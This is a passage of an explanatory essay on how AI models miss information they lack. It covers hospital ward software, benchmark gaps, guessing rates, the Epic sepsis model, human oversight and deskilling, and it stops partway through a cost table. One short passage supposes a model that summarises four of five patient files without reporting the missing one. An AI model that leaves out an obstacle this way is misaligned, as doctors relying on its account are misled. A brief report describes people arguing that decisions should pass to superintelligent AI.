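
Newer methods extract more than a single probability from a model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that produces explanations in ordinary language, again without labels. Someone who reads such an explanation may learn something nobody thought to ask about. Researchers still need to check the explanation, for example by changing the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. Singh and colleagues point out that researchers can do this far more thoroughly with a model than with a human brain, because they can observe every step of the model's computation.

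### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Researchers can sometimes extract knowledge from a model that cannot explain it. AlphaZero, a program made by DeepMind, became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself, without studying human games. It has no language, so it cannot explain its moves. In a 2025 *PNAS* study, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in AlphaZero's activations that might correspond to chess concepts. They kept the patterns that they could teach to another AI system and that contained something missing from human games.

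They turned each of these concepts into puzzles instead of trying to put it into words. The puzzles were positions in which the concept affected AlphaZero's choice of move. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried some of the puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and finally tried a new set. All four did better on the new set than on the first.

Four players are too few to show how much other people would gain, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the kind of puzzle. But these players had very little left to learn from other people, and they improved as an apprentice would, by studying examples of a master's work. They could also test a surprising move by analysing what would follow. A doctor who studied a medical model's surprising warnings would have to wait to see what happened to the patients, and treating them could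 change the outcome.

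## Would anyone notice that something is missing?

A surprising warning at least gives a doctor something to look into, but the software on the ward gave none about the man with the hip operation. It put his risk at 2%, as it did for thousands of patients who recovered, so nobody could have told from that figure that his case was different. Hospitals rely on tests to decide whether to trust such software, but a test can lack the same facts the software lacks.

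### Testing on the same records

Developers usually set aside some of their data before training and test the finished model on it. Suppose the hospital has 100,000 old charts, trains the software on 80,000 and tests it on the other 20,000. Because those 20,000 are new to the software, the test can show whether it has only memorised its training cases. But anything the staff never wrote down is missing from both sets of charts.

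A few of the 20,000 patients will have got worse without any sign on their charts. The software gives them a low risk, and the test counts these estimates as errors, but they look exactly like errors due to bad luck. Every other model that reads only the charts makes the same errors, so comparing the software with its competitors does not reveal them. The hospital may conclude, perhaps correctly, that it has the best model available. It may also conclude that nobody could have avoided the remaining errors, which is wrong because the nurse avoided one.

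Records can also contain clues that will be missing once the software is in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) mentions a program for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around spots they already thought were cancerous. If the test photographs also have ink marks, such a program scores well partly by copying the doctors' judgments. It can't do this when it examines a spot before any doctor has.

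### Calibration does not reveal the gap

A careful buyer may also ask whether the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Imagine 100 patients with identical charts. Ten of them will die within a month, and a doctor at the bedside can tell which ten. A model that reads only the charts gives each patient a 10% risk. To check calibration, the hospital counts the deaths among all patients given a 10% risk. It finds ten in a hundred, so the model is perfectly calibrated.

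The model still gives all these patients the same estimate. If the hospital has ten intensive-care beds and relies on the model, it has to draw lots, and on average only one bed will go to a patient who is about to die. The doctor would choose all ten correctly. The average squared error does show the difference, since it is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09 for the model and 0 for the doctor. But the hospital can calculate the doctor's error only if somebody asked for her opinion and wrote it down.

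No real doctor is this good, but the same problem arises with one who does somewhat better than chance. The model would give the same 10% estimate whether nobody could have foreseen the ten deaths or a person in the room could have foreseen them all. So even an accurate report of the model's uncertainty does not show whether somebody else could reduce it.

### Nothing on the chart looks unusual

Some systems detect unfamiliar inputs. A simple detector measures how far a new chart is from the most similar charts in the training data. If the hospital trained its software on adults and somebody enters the chart of a healthy two-year-old with a pulse of 120, even the nearest charts will be far away, and the system can decline to give an estimate.

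Thousands of patients have charts similar to that of the man with the hip operation. His chart left out what was unusual about him, so a detector has nothing to pick up. Making the detector more sensitive would not help, because any setting that flagged him would also flag nearly everybody else.

Designers can also have a system abstain when its estimate is uncertain, for instance between 30% and 70%, but an estimate of 2% is far outside that range, so the system would not abstain. Or they can train several models and send a case to a doctor when the models disagree. But all the models would receive the same normal chart and would probably predict that the patient was fine.

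### Models with equal scores can behave differently

Disagreement between models is more useful for finding another kind of gap, where the inputs contain what the decision needs but the model relies on the wrong part of them. Suppose infected patients in a hospital's records nearly always have both a fever and a fast pulse. One model learns to detect infection from temperature and another from pulse, and they get the same test score. The hospital then opens a ward for heart patients, many of whom take drugs that slow the pulse. The model that relies on pulse will miss infections there.

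D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification. Training can produce many models that do equally well on the test, so their test results are no basis for choosing among them. The hospital may get one model rather than another because of a choice as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training.

They demonstrated this with a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They made ten copies that differed only in random starting values for the last stage of training, then compared the copies on 3,712 ordinary test images and on 287 from a type of camera that was not in the training data. Accuracy varied more between copies on the new camera's images. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar types of camera but clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital with the new camera could not have used the ordinary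 test results to choose between them.

The 287 images are a small sample, but the researchers found the same pattern elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of a program that names the objects in photographs. A copy's accuracy typically differed from the average by about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. A larger program trained on more data did much better on pixelated photographs, but its copies' accuracy still varied about eight times as much on them as on ordinary ones.

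These experiments are from 2020, and today's language models learn from far more varied data, but the logic still applies to any model whose developers check it only on familiar cases. Anyone who buys a single finished model also never sees the other copies, so they can't notice where the copies disagree.

### Tests favour work that is easy to grade

Tests of language models can also miss a gap because ordinary work takes longer to grade than self-contained problems. A program can grade a maths answer instantly, but an expert needs time to judge whether a report would satisfy a client. Developers therefore have many more results for self-contained problems.

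According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. It scored 42.8% on a test of whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's change to the project. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, released the test in October 2026 and describes it in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026).

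Cognition contrasts the tasks in its coding test, FrontierCode, with one from another test, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The Terminal-Bench task is to speed up a program for comparing networks. Its instructions list what to leave out, describe how the hidden checks work, and require the new version to be at least 5,000 times faster. FrontierCode's instructions are less explicit. For example, they may report a mistake in one part of a program when a similar part contains the same mistake, and a good programmer would find and correct both. Maintainers also expect newcomers to follow the project's conventions and reuse existing code, usually without being told.

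To build the test, Cognition had to turn such expectations into written criteria. More than 20 experienced developers each spent over 40 hours per task on projects they maintained. A solution that fails a blocking criterion scores zero, and the other criteria add up to a weighted score, so a score of 42.8% does not mean the model completed 42.8% of the tasks. The changes are also large, so part of the difference from the mathematics score may reflect their size and difficulty rather than unstated requirements.

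A comparison of two coding tests is somewhat fairer. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real tasks from public software projects, and 29.3% on the first version of FrontierCode. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) designed that version, described in *Introducing FrontierCode*, to measure the quality of code as well as whether it worked. A buyer who saw only the SWE-Bench Pro score would not have learned how often a maintainer would object to the model's code.

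Models are also improving quickly at this kind of work. NewsBricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1. But even a perfect score would leave some gaps untested, because the requirements Cognition includes are ones that a model can reasonably work out from the instructions and the existing code. If a maintainer remembers that an important customer still uses an old feature, but nothing in the code reflects this, the test cannot fairly penalise a model for removing it.

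The maintainers also missed things. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's model solution differs from the change the project had accepted, and Cognition's audits often found unusual cases that the accepted version handled badly. An AI agent found a security weakness in one accepted version, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers after a person had checked it.

### A convincing picture of a faulty building

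The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) covers a wider range of work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether a model's work on 240 paid freelance projects is at least as good as what a professional delivered. At first, the best system met that standard in 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score to 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

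The evaluators are expensive, so the researchers tested whether an AI judge could replace them. The judge ranked the models in the right order but scored their work far too high, by a factor of almost three for GPT-5.5. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, although its 3D model was faulty. Finding the fault required opening the 3D model in the right software and inspecting it. The Decoder notes that AI systems are particularly bad at operating such software, so the judge had much the same weakness as the models it was judging.

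Fluent writing can hide a gap in the same way as the picture. Readers who don't know a subject can tell whether an explanation is clear, but not whether it leaves out something a specialist would mention. They may think they understand more than they do.

People who know the work well are more likely to notice. The research group Epoch AI tried models on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met about 65% of the criteria on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newer ones named in the title, and none reached the standard expected of an employee. These are one organisation's tasks and standards, but the staff knew from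 experience what finished work should contain.

### Guesses and unreported obstacles

A gap would be easier to notice if models admitted when they did not know something. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions that a model may decline to answer. By its figures in the autumn of 2026, the rate at which leading models guess ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

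These percentages are easy to misread. The company calls them hallucination rates, and calculates them as

wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not answer correctly

A rate of 59% therefore means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and otherwise mostly declined. It does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong.

One model can give more right answers than another and also more wrong ones. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* also gives each model an overall score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 with a guess rate of 11%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 with a guess rate of 50%. These figures imply roughly the following results for every 1,000 questions.

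| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 650 | 175 | 175 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 585 | 45 | 370 |

Opus gave more right answers than Carbon, but about 21% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 7% of Carbon's. A user who cannot check the answers may be better off with Carbon. Both did much better than the models of a year earlier, the best of which scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

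Declining to answer helps when somebody asks for a fact that the model lacks. It would not have helped on the ward, because the software had a good answer to the question it was asked, and nobody had asked whether the man was behaving normally.

A model might also fail to report an obstacle it encounters. Suppose a doctor asks a model to summarise a patient's history from five files, and one of them is missing. If the model summarises the other four without reporting this, the doctor may assume the patient has no allergies when the allergies were listed in the missing file.

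This kind of omission is easier to catch than most, because a hospital could use an ordinary program to record which files the model opened. The doctor would then not have to rely on the model's own account.

### The sepsis model

Hospitals have already used a model that performed much worse in practice than in its developer's tests. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American medical records software company, released a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

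*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis. Doctors gave timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the 843, so only about one alert in 38 might have sped up a patient's treatment.

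University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference mainly to the labels. Epic identified sepsis cases from hospital bills and dated the onset to when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. A test that used the same labels could not show how well the model did on sepsis that doctors had missed or recognised late.

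The model also used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspected sepsis and prescribed them, the prescription could raise the patient's score, so the score partly reflected the doctor's own judgement. The Michigan researchers used a definition of sepsis closer to the one US health authorities use, and excluded scores from after a doctor had already acted. Karandeep Singh, who led the work, disagreed with Epic about what counts as sepsis and when it begins, but did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. A hospital that saw only Epic's AUC would not have known that it depended on these choices.

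### What tests at new sites find and miss

The Michigan result was fairly typical. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined it with tests at ten other sites and calculated an average AUC of 0.65. In one of the studies, which covered nine hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so a good result at one hospital is weak evidence about another. But outside tests sometimes support the developer's results. Epic's deterioration index, which does roughly the same job as the invented ward software, averaged 0.79 in outside tests, close to the 0.80 from Epic's own.

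Epic released a new version of the sepsis model in 2022. It dealt with some of the criticisms, and hospitals could adjust it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version at four health systems, on 227,091 visits and stays. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. When they set it to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version.

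This test was much better than one on the developer's own data, but it still depended on what doctors had noticed. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a sample to look for infection and given antibiotics. If a patient had sepsis but nobody suspected or treated it, the model's failure to detect it would not count as a miss. The alerts may also have prompted some of the samples and prescriptions, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no change in the overall rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, so they think this effect was probably small.

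Testing at more sites will not reveal that information is missing if every site leaves it out of its records. A test at a new hospital can show that a model fails with sicker patients or different equipment. But if no hospital records whether patients are joking as usual, the ward software could pass at a hundred hospitals without anyone noticing the gap. A small trial is also likely to miss a gap that matters only in rare cases.

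### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the software runs on current patients but staff do not see its output, so its alerts cannot distort the outcomes by changing what doctors do. Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston, ran Epic's new sepsis model this way in the autumn of 2024. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,951 Tufts hospital stays and found that the model's measured performance depended heavily on whether results were counted by patient or by prediction.

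The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. The usual method keeps one score for each stay. For a patient who developed sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for any other patient, it takes the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one.

The method ignores some false alarms. If an alert goes off on Monday and the patient develops sepsis on Friday, Monday's alert does not count against the model. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, typically after about five hours compared with nearly seven days for those with sepsis, so the model has fewer chances to be wrong about them. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also checked the scores hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

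They then simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for too many alerts. The AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. A false alarm in the morning could silence a correct one in the afternoon. Staff who received these alerts would have had a very different impression of the model from someone who read the figure of 0.86.

The hour-by-hour figures may be worse than other hospitals should expect, because Tufts used the general version of the model. Wong, Currey and colleagues studied four health systems that had each adjusted the model to their own patients, and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when they checked individual scores against the next 12 hours. The Tufts test also used the same definition of sepsis that Epic had used to develop the new version, so it could not reveal flaws in that definition. Nobody saw the alerts in this silent trial, so it cannot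 show how staff would have responded to them or whether staff would have come to rely on them too much.

### Following up disagreements

A hospital can also look at cases where staff went against the software. Each time a nurse calls a doctor about a patient with a low risk estimate, somebody could ask her what she noticed and later check how the patient did. If several nurses mention changes in behaviour and their patients often turn out to be ill, the hospital has found a gap in the software and has some idea of what it is missing. A silent trial or a test at a new site would not explain the gap.

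Good care can hide a danger in the outcomes, as with the asthma patients. If a nurse's call leads to early treatment and the patient never gets worse, the records seem to confirm the software's low estimate of the risk. So the hospital would have to record the blood test result as well as what happened to the patient.

Following up disagreements also misses every case where the staff agreed with the software or were too busy to object. To find some of these cases, the hospital could ask nurses, before they see the software's estimate, for a quick opinion on a random sample of patients, and then apply a test like the one Alur and colleagues designed. That would show whether the nurses know something the charts do not contain. If the nurses notice no sign of a patient's infection and the charts contain none, comparing the two will not reveal it.

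## Can human oversight supply what the model lacks?

Many institutions accept that their software lacks some relevant knowledge because a person makes the final decision. This worked on the ward, where the nurse called a doctor even though the software put the man's risk at 2%. In general, it works only if the person has knowledge the software lacks, recognises when a case depends on that knowledge, overrules the software when it is wrong but not when it is right, and keeps their skill after years of working with it.

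Small shortfalls at each step of human oversight add up to a large one. Suppose the software misses 100 patients a year. If the nurse on duty has the missing information about 60 of them, sees that it matters for half of those, and gets a doctor to act four times out of five, the hospital catches 24 of the 100.

### What the person knows that the model does not

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much some of this extra knowledge is worth. They asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients at Stanford and estimate the probability of various conditions. The radiologists saw some X-rays with predictions from an AI model that had learned only from X-rays, and some without. Independently of this, they saw some with the patient's clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital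 signs and laboratory results.

The patient's history can change what an image means. A pale patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pneumonia is likely; without one, cancer becomes more likely. With the history, the radiologists' estimates were on average 4% closer to the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The gain is small, but it shows that the radiologists could use information that the model lacked. Their advantage, like that of the emergency doctors who passed Alur and colleagues' test, may have come from facts that someone could write down. Here the facts were already in the file, but privacy rules and the work of removing patients' names had made them hard to use for training.

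A supervisor has no such advantage if she has only the same data as the model. A doctor who approved the ward software's estimates from an office, looking at the same charts, would not hear about the jokes.

### Noticing that a case is an exception

People who work with software can rely on it too much, which researchers call automation bias. They may do nothing because the software raised no alarm, or act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. They can also ignore good advice from the software because they have seen it fail.

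A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how experienced staff respond when a score is wrong. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to score each family's risk from 1 to 20. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so some families got the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

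The workers paid attention to the tool. They investigated 71% of the reports that deserved its highest warning, compared with 58% of similar reports before they had the tool. But they did not rely on the score alone. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

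The workers were less successful with false warnings. The highest warning made an investigation the default, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to refuse one. They investigated 66% of all reports with this warning and 57% of those that received it by mistake. In some of the mistaken cases, what the caller said may still have justified an investigation.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers still heard the calls and could open the original records, where the family's history appeared correctly. They think it also helped that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people hired later would do as well.

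The workers may not have noticed any errors in the scores. They could have produced the same pattern by judging each report mainly on the call and the records, because the families with wrongly low scores really did look worse. That is still useful oversight, but it depends on workers forming their own opinions. The study also provides little evidence about unwritten knowledge, since much of what the faulty scores left out was on the workers' screens.

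### Overruling the software in the right cases

The radiologists did worse at combining their opinion with the model's. The model was more accurate than 78% of them. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the model's, but on average didn't make them more accurate. The predictions improved accuracy when the model was confident that a condition was absent, and reduced it when the model was unsure.

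Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a formula for how people revise an estimate. The formula uses odds, so a probability of 50% becomes odds of 1 and 90% becomes odds of 9.

log(new odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(old odds)

A perfect reasoner gives full weight to both her own assessment and the AI's evidence (*b* = *d* = 1), and counts only what the AI adds to what she has already seen. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight (*b* was smaller than *d*). They also treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

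In an invented example, a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of pneumonia at 50%. The AI's prediction is based only on the same shadow and, taken by itself, would multiply the odds by 9. The right answer is still 50%, because she has already taken the shadow into account. If she treats the AI as an independent second opinion, her odds rise to 9 and her estimate to 90%. If she also distrusts the AI and gives it only half weight (*b* = 0.5), she multiplies the odds by the square root of 9, which is 3, and her estimate is 75%. Her distrust reduces the error here, but it would make her estimate less accurate whenever the AI had found something new.

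Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless training can correct these habits, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Their method uses the AI's prediction to decide which. That may suit X-rays, but it would be risky on the ward, where a confident estimate of 2% would probably have left the case of the man with the hip operation to the software alone.

Researchers call it complementarity when a person and a model do better together than either does alone. This is uncommon in experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results.

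| People with AI, compared with | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where that was the people | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 |

So AI usually improved people's decisions, but an institution that cared only about the measured result would have done better, on average, by using either the person or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. For identifying birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

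Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no reliable difference. The person had the final say in more than 95% of the systems, so the finding applies directly to the usual form of oversight. The models are now old, and newer ones are better at many tasks, so the AI is probably more accurate than the person more often than it was then. But the average accuracy of the ward's decisions is a poor measure of what the nurse contributed, because it will hardly change if she rescues one patient in a thousand.

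A hospital also cannot use complementarity to settle a particular disagreement. As Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, it can be calculated only once the outcomes are known. A good record over past cases gives some reason to trust the combination, but the nurse cannot tell from it whether to believe the software in a particular case. The measure is also relative, so a poor doctor and a poor model can achieve complementarity by doing slightly better together than either does alone, even if their joint performance is still poor.

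### Keeping the skill

Even a person who oversees software well today may get worse at it with less practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They were taking part in a trial, so the AI was on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

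The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Differences in the patients' age and sex did not account for the drop. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less focused and motivated without it.

Other explanations are possible. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the free places from their waiting lists. They did nearly twice as many of the examinations covered by the study as before, so the patients may have differed in ways nobody recorded, and the doctors may have been more hurried. Examinations with the AI switched on found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier unaided rate. Both figures could be explained by a change in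 patients or workload, or by a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed about the same.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming the AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill.

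A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

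| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

For both groups, the difference between the first and last columns could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but the improvement did not last. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the effect there may end when the AI is withdrawn. If so, a hospital that keeps its AI would still see the effect. The Norwegian result is also less reassuring than it looks, because the experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI and so had little reason to rely on it, and three of the less experienced ones did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase.

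All the doctors in both studies had learned to examine patients without AI, so neither study shows what happens to people who train with it from the start. The nurse could also lose her advantage without losing any skill. If the hospital relied on the software to watch its patients and cut the time she spent with them, she would no longer be there to notice a missing joke.

### Working with a model of unknown quality

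The radiologists had seen the model's test results and fifty examples of its work. People often know much less about the model they are using, because it is new or nobody has tested it on their task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, worked out when such users can be sure of benefiting from the AI.

In their model, a person and an AI each predict a number, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital. She knows how good her own predictions are. She also knows how closely the AI's resemble hers, because she can ask it for as many as she likes. She does not know how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth, since outcomes take time and money to collect. She can adjust her prediction as follows:

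new prediction = her prediction + *b* × (the AI's prediction − what she expected it to predict)

If she knew how good the AI was, she could choose *b* to suit, and would gain whenever the AI told her anything new. Since she doesn't, she needs a small positive *b* that improves her predictions however good or bad the AI turns out to be, within the limits she considers possible. Such a *b* exists only if

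γ < δ × *u*

Here δ is the lowest covariance she thinks the AI's predictions could have with the truth, γ is the highest covariance its errors could have with hers, and *u* is the share of the variation in the truth that her predictions don't explain.

If the AI's forecasts tend to be too high when hers are too low, γ is negative, and she gains as long as δ is above zero. If they tend to make the same mistakes, whether she gains depends on how good she is. With δ at 0.5, a poor forecaster who leaves 80% of the variation unexplained can tolerate a γ of up to 0.4, while a good one who leaves 20% unexplained can tolerate only 0.1. An untested AI that shares people's mistakes is therefore a safe help mainly to those who are bad at the task, and they might do better to let the AI decide.

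Byun and Wilder then compared people's errors with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. On a set of 7,383 human forecasts, the errors were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.96. But the human forecasts were poor, and rescaling alone cut their average squared error from 0.51 to 0.15, so skilled forecasters might share fewer of the model's mistakes. For predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22. The researchers tried 12 combinations of instructions and tasks to make the model's errors differ from people's. Only one, telling the model to be contrarian about the social science experiments, produced a negative correlation, and the resulting gain in accuracy was small.

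### Pointing out what a recommendation left out

Software can also help by pointing a person to information that an existing recommendation does not reflect. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to do this in *COMPLLLM*. Suppose a doctor has a program's estimate of heart disease from an X-ray and a radiologist's written report. The method, ComplLLM, has four steps.

1. A language model lists the findings that occur in many past reports, such as an enlarged heart, and marks which reports contain each one.
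2. A statistical model estimates how much each finding changes the chance of disease when the program's estimate is already known.
3. For each past case, the method selects the smallest set of findings that would most improve on a decision based on the estimate alone.
4. Training teaches the language model to name such findings in new reports. It earns more reward the more they improve the decision, and none if it names a finding that the report does not contain.

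An important finding is therefore left out if the estimate already reflects it. This avoids the radiologists' mistake of counting the same shadow twice.

The researchers tested the method with 232 people recruited online, who each judged whether 28 conversations between people and chatbots were toxic. Participants always saw the conversation and a recommendation based on the ratings of one demographic group. A judgment counted as correct if it matched the majority view of a larger, more varied group of raters. Each participant received four kinds of help, one for every set of seven conversations.

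| Additional help | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Findings chosen without regard to the recommendation | 48.0% |
| A model's direct prediction of the answer | 48.2% |
| Findings chosen by ComplLLM | 60.9% |

The direct prediction was the most informative about the answer but did not help. People apparently made better use of a reason they could check against the conversation than of another verdict. The 11-point improvement is too large to be due to chance, although the participants were not experts and the correct answer was a matter of opinion.

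Guo and colleagues also showed the medical version to two doctors, who reviewed six patients between them. The doctors judged most of its findings relevant, but one noticed that it had omitted a patient's history of heart trouble. The method also discards findings that are rare in past reports, because it cannot estimate their value reliably, and these would probably include a note that a patient had stopped joking.

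### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort emergency patients by urgency or decide who receives public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

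Under Article 10, the data used to train and test a system must take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. A developer who trained a vaccination planner only on data from countries with reliable electricity would have trouble meeting this duty in a region where electricity is unreliable.

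These duties were due to apply from August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. The Act addresses several of the conditions for useful oversight, especially competence and the power to override, but it does not require anyone to show that the overseer has knowledge the system lacks or that her overrides improve decisions.

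### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies have argued in public over whether people should keep the final say. On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). Axios also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for keeping humans in charge.

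Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is hard to apply to a child-welfare hotline. Scoring a call is a task, but the state uses the scores to help decide which families to investigate.

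## What changes when a mistake is very costly

A wrong score on the child welfare hotline can waste a social worker's afternoon or leave a child in danger, and accuracy counts either as one mistake. Counting them equally does little harm when all mistakes are about equally serious, but when a few are far worse than the rest, a model can be right almost every time and still do most of its damage in cases that hardly affect its average accuracy.

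### An accurate model with a large expected loss

Suppose a group of hospitals uses the ward software for 100,000 patients. For 99,000 of them, everything that matters is on the chart, and the software is right 99% of the time. The other 1,000 cases depend on something that isn't on the chart, such as a change in the patient's manner, and the software is right in 60% of them. A mistake in the first group, such as an unnecessary blood test, does 1 unit of harm, while a mistake in the second, such as an untreated infection, does 1,000 units.

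| Cases | Number | Mistakes | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99,000 | 990 | 1 | 990 |
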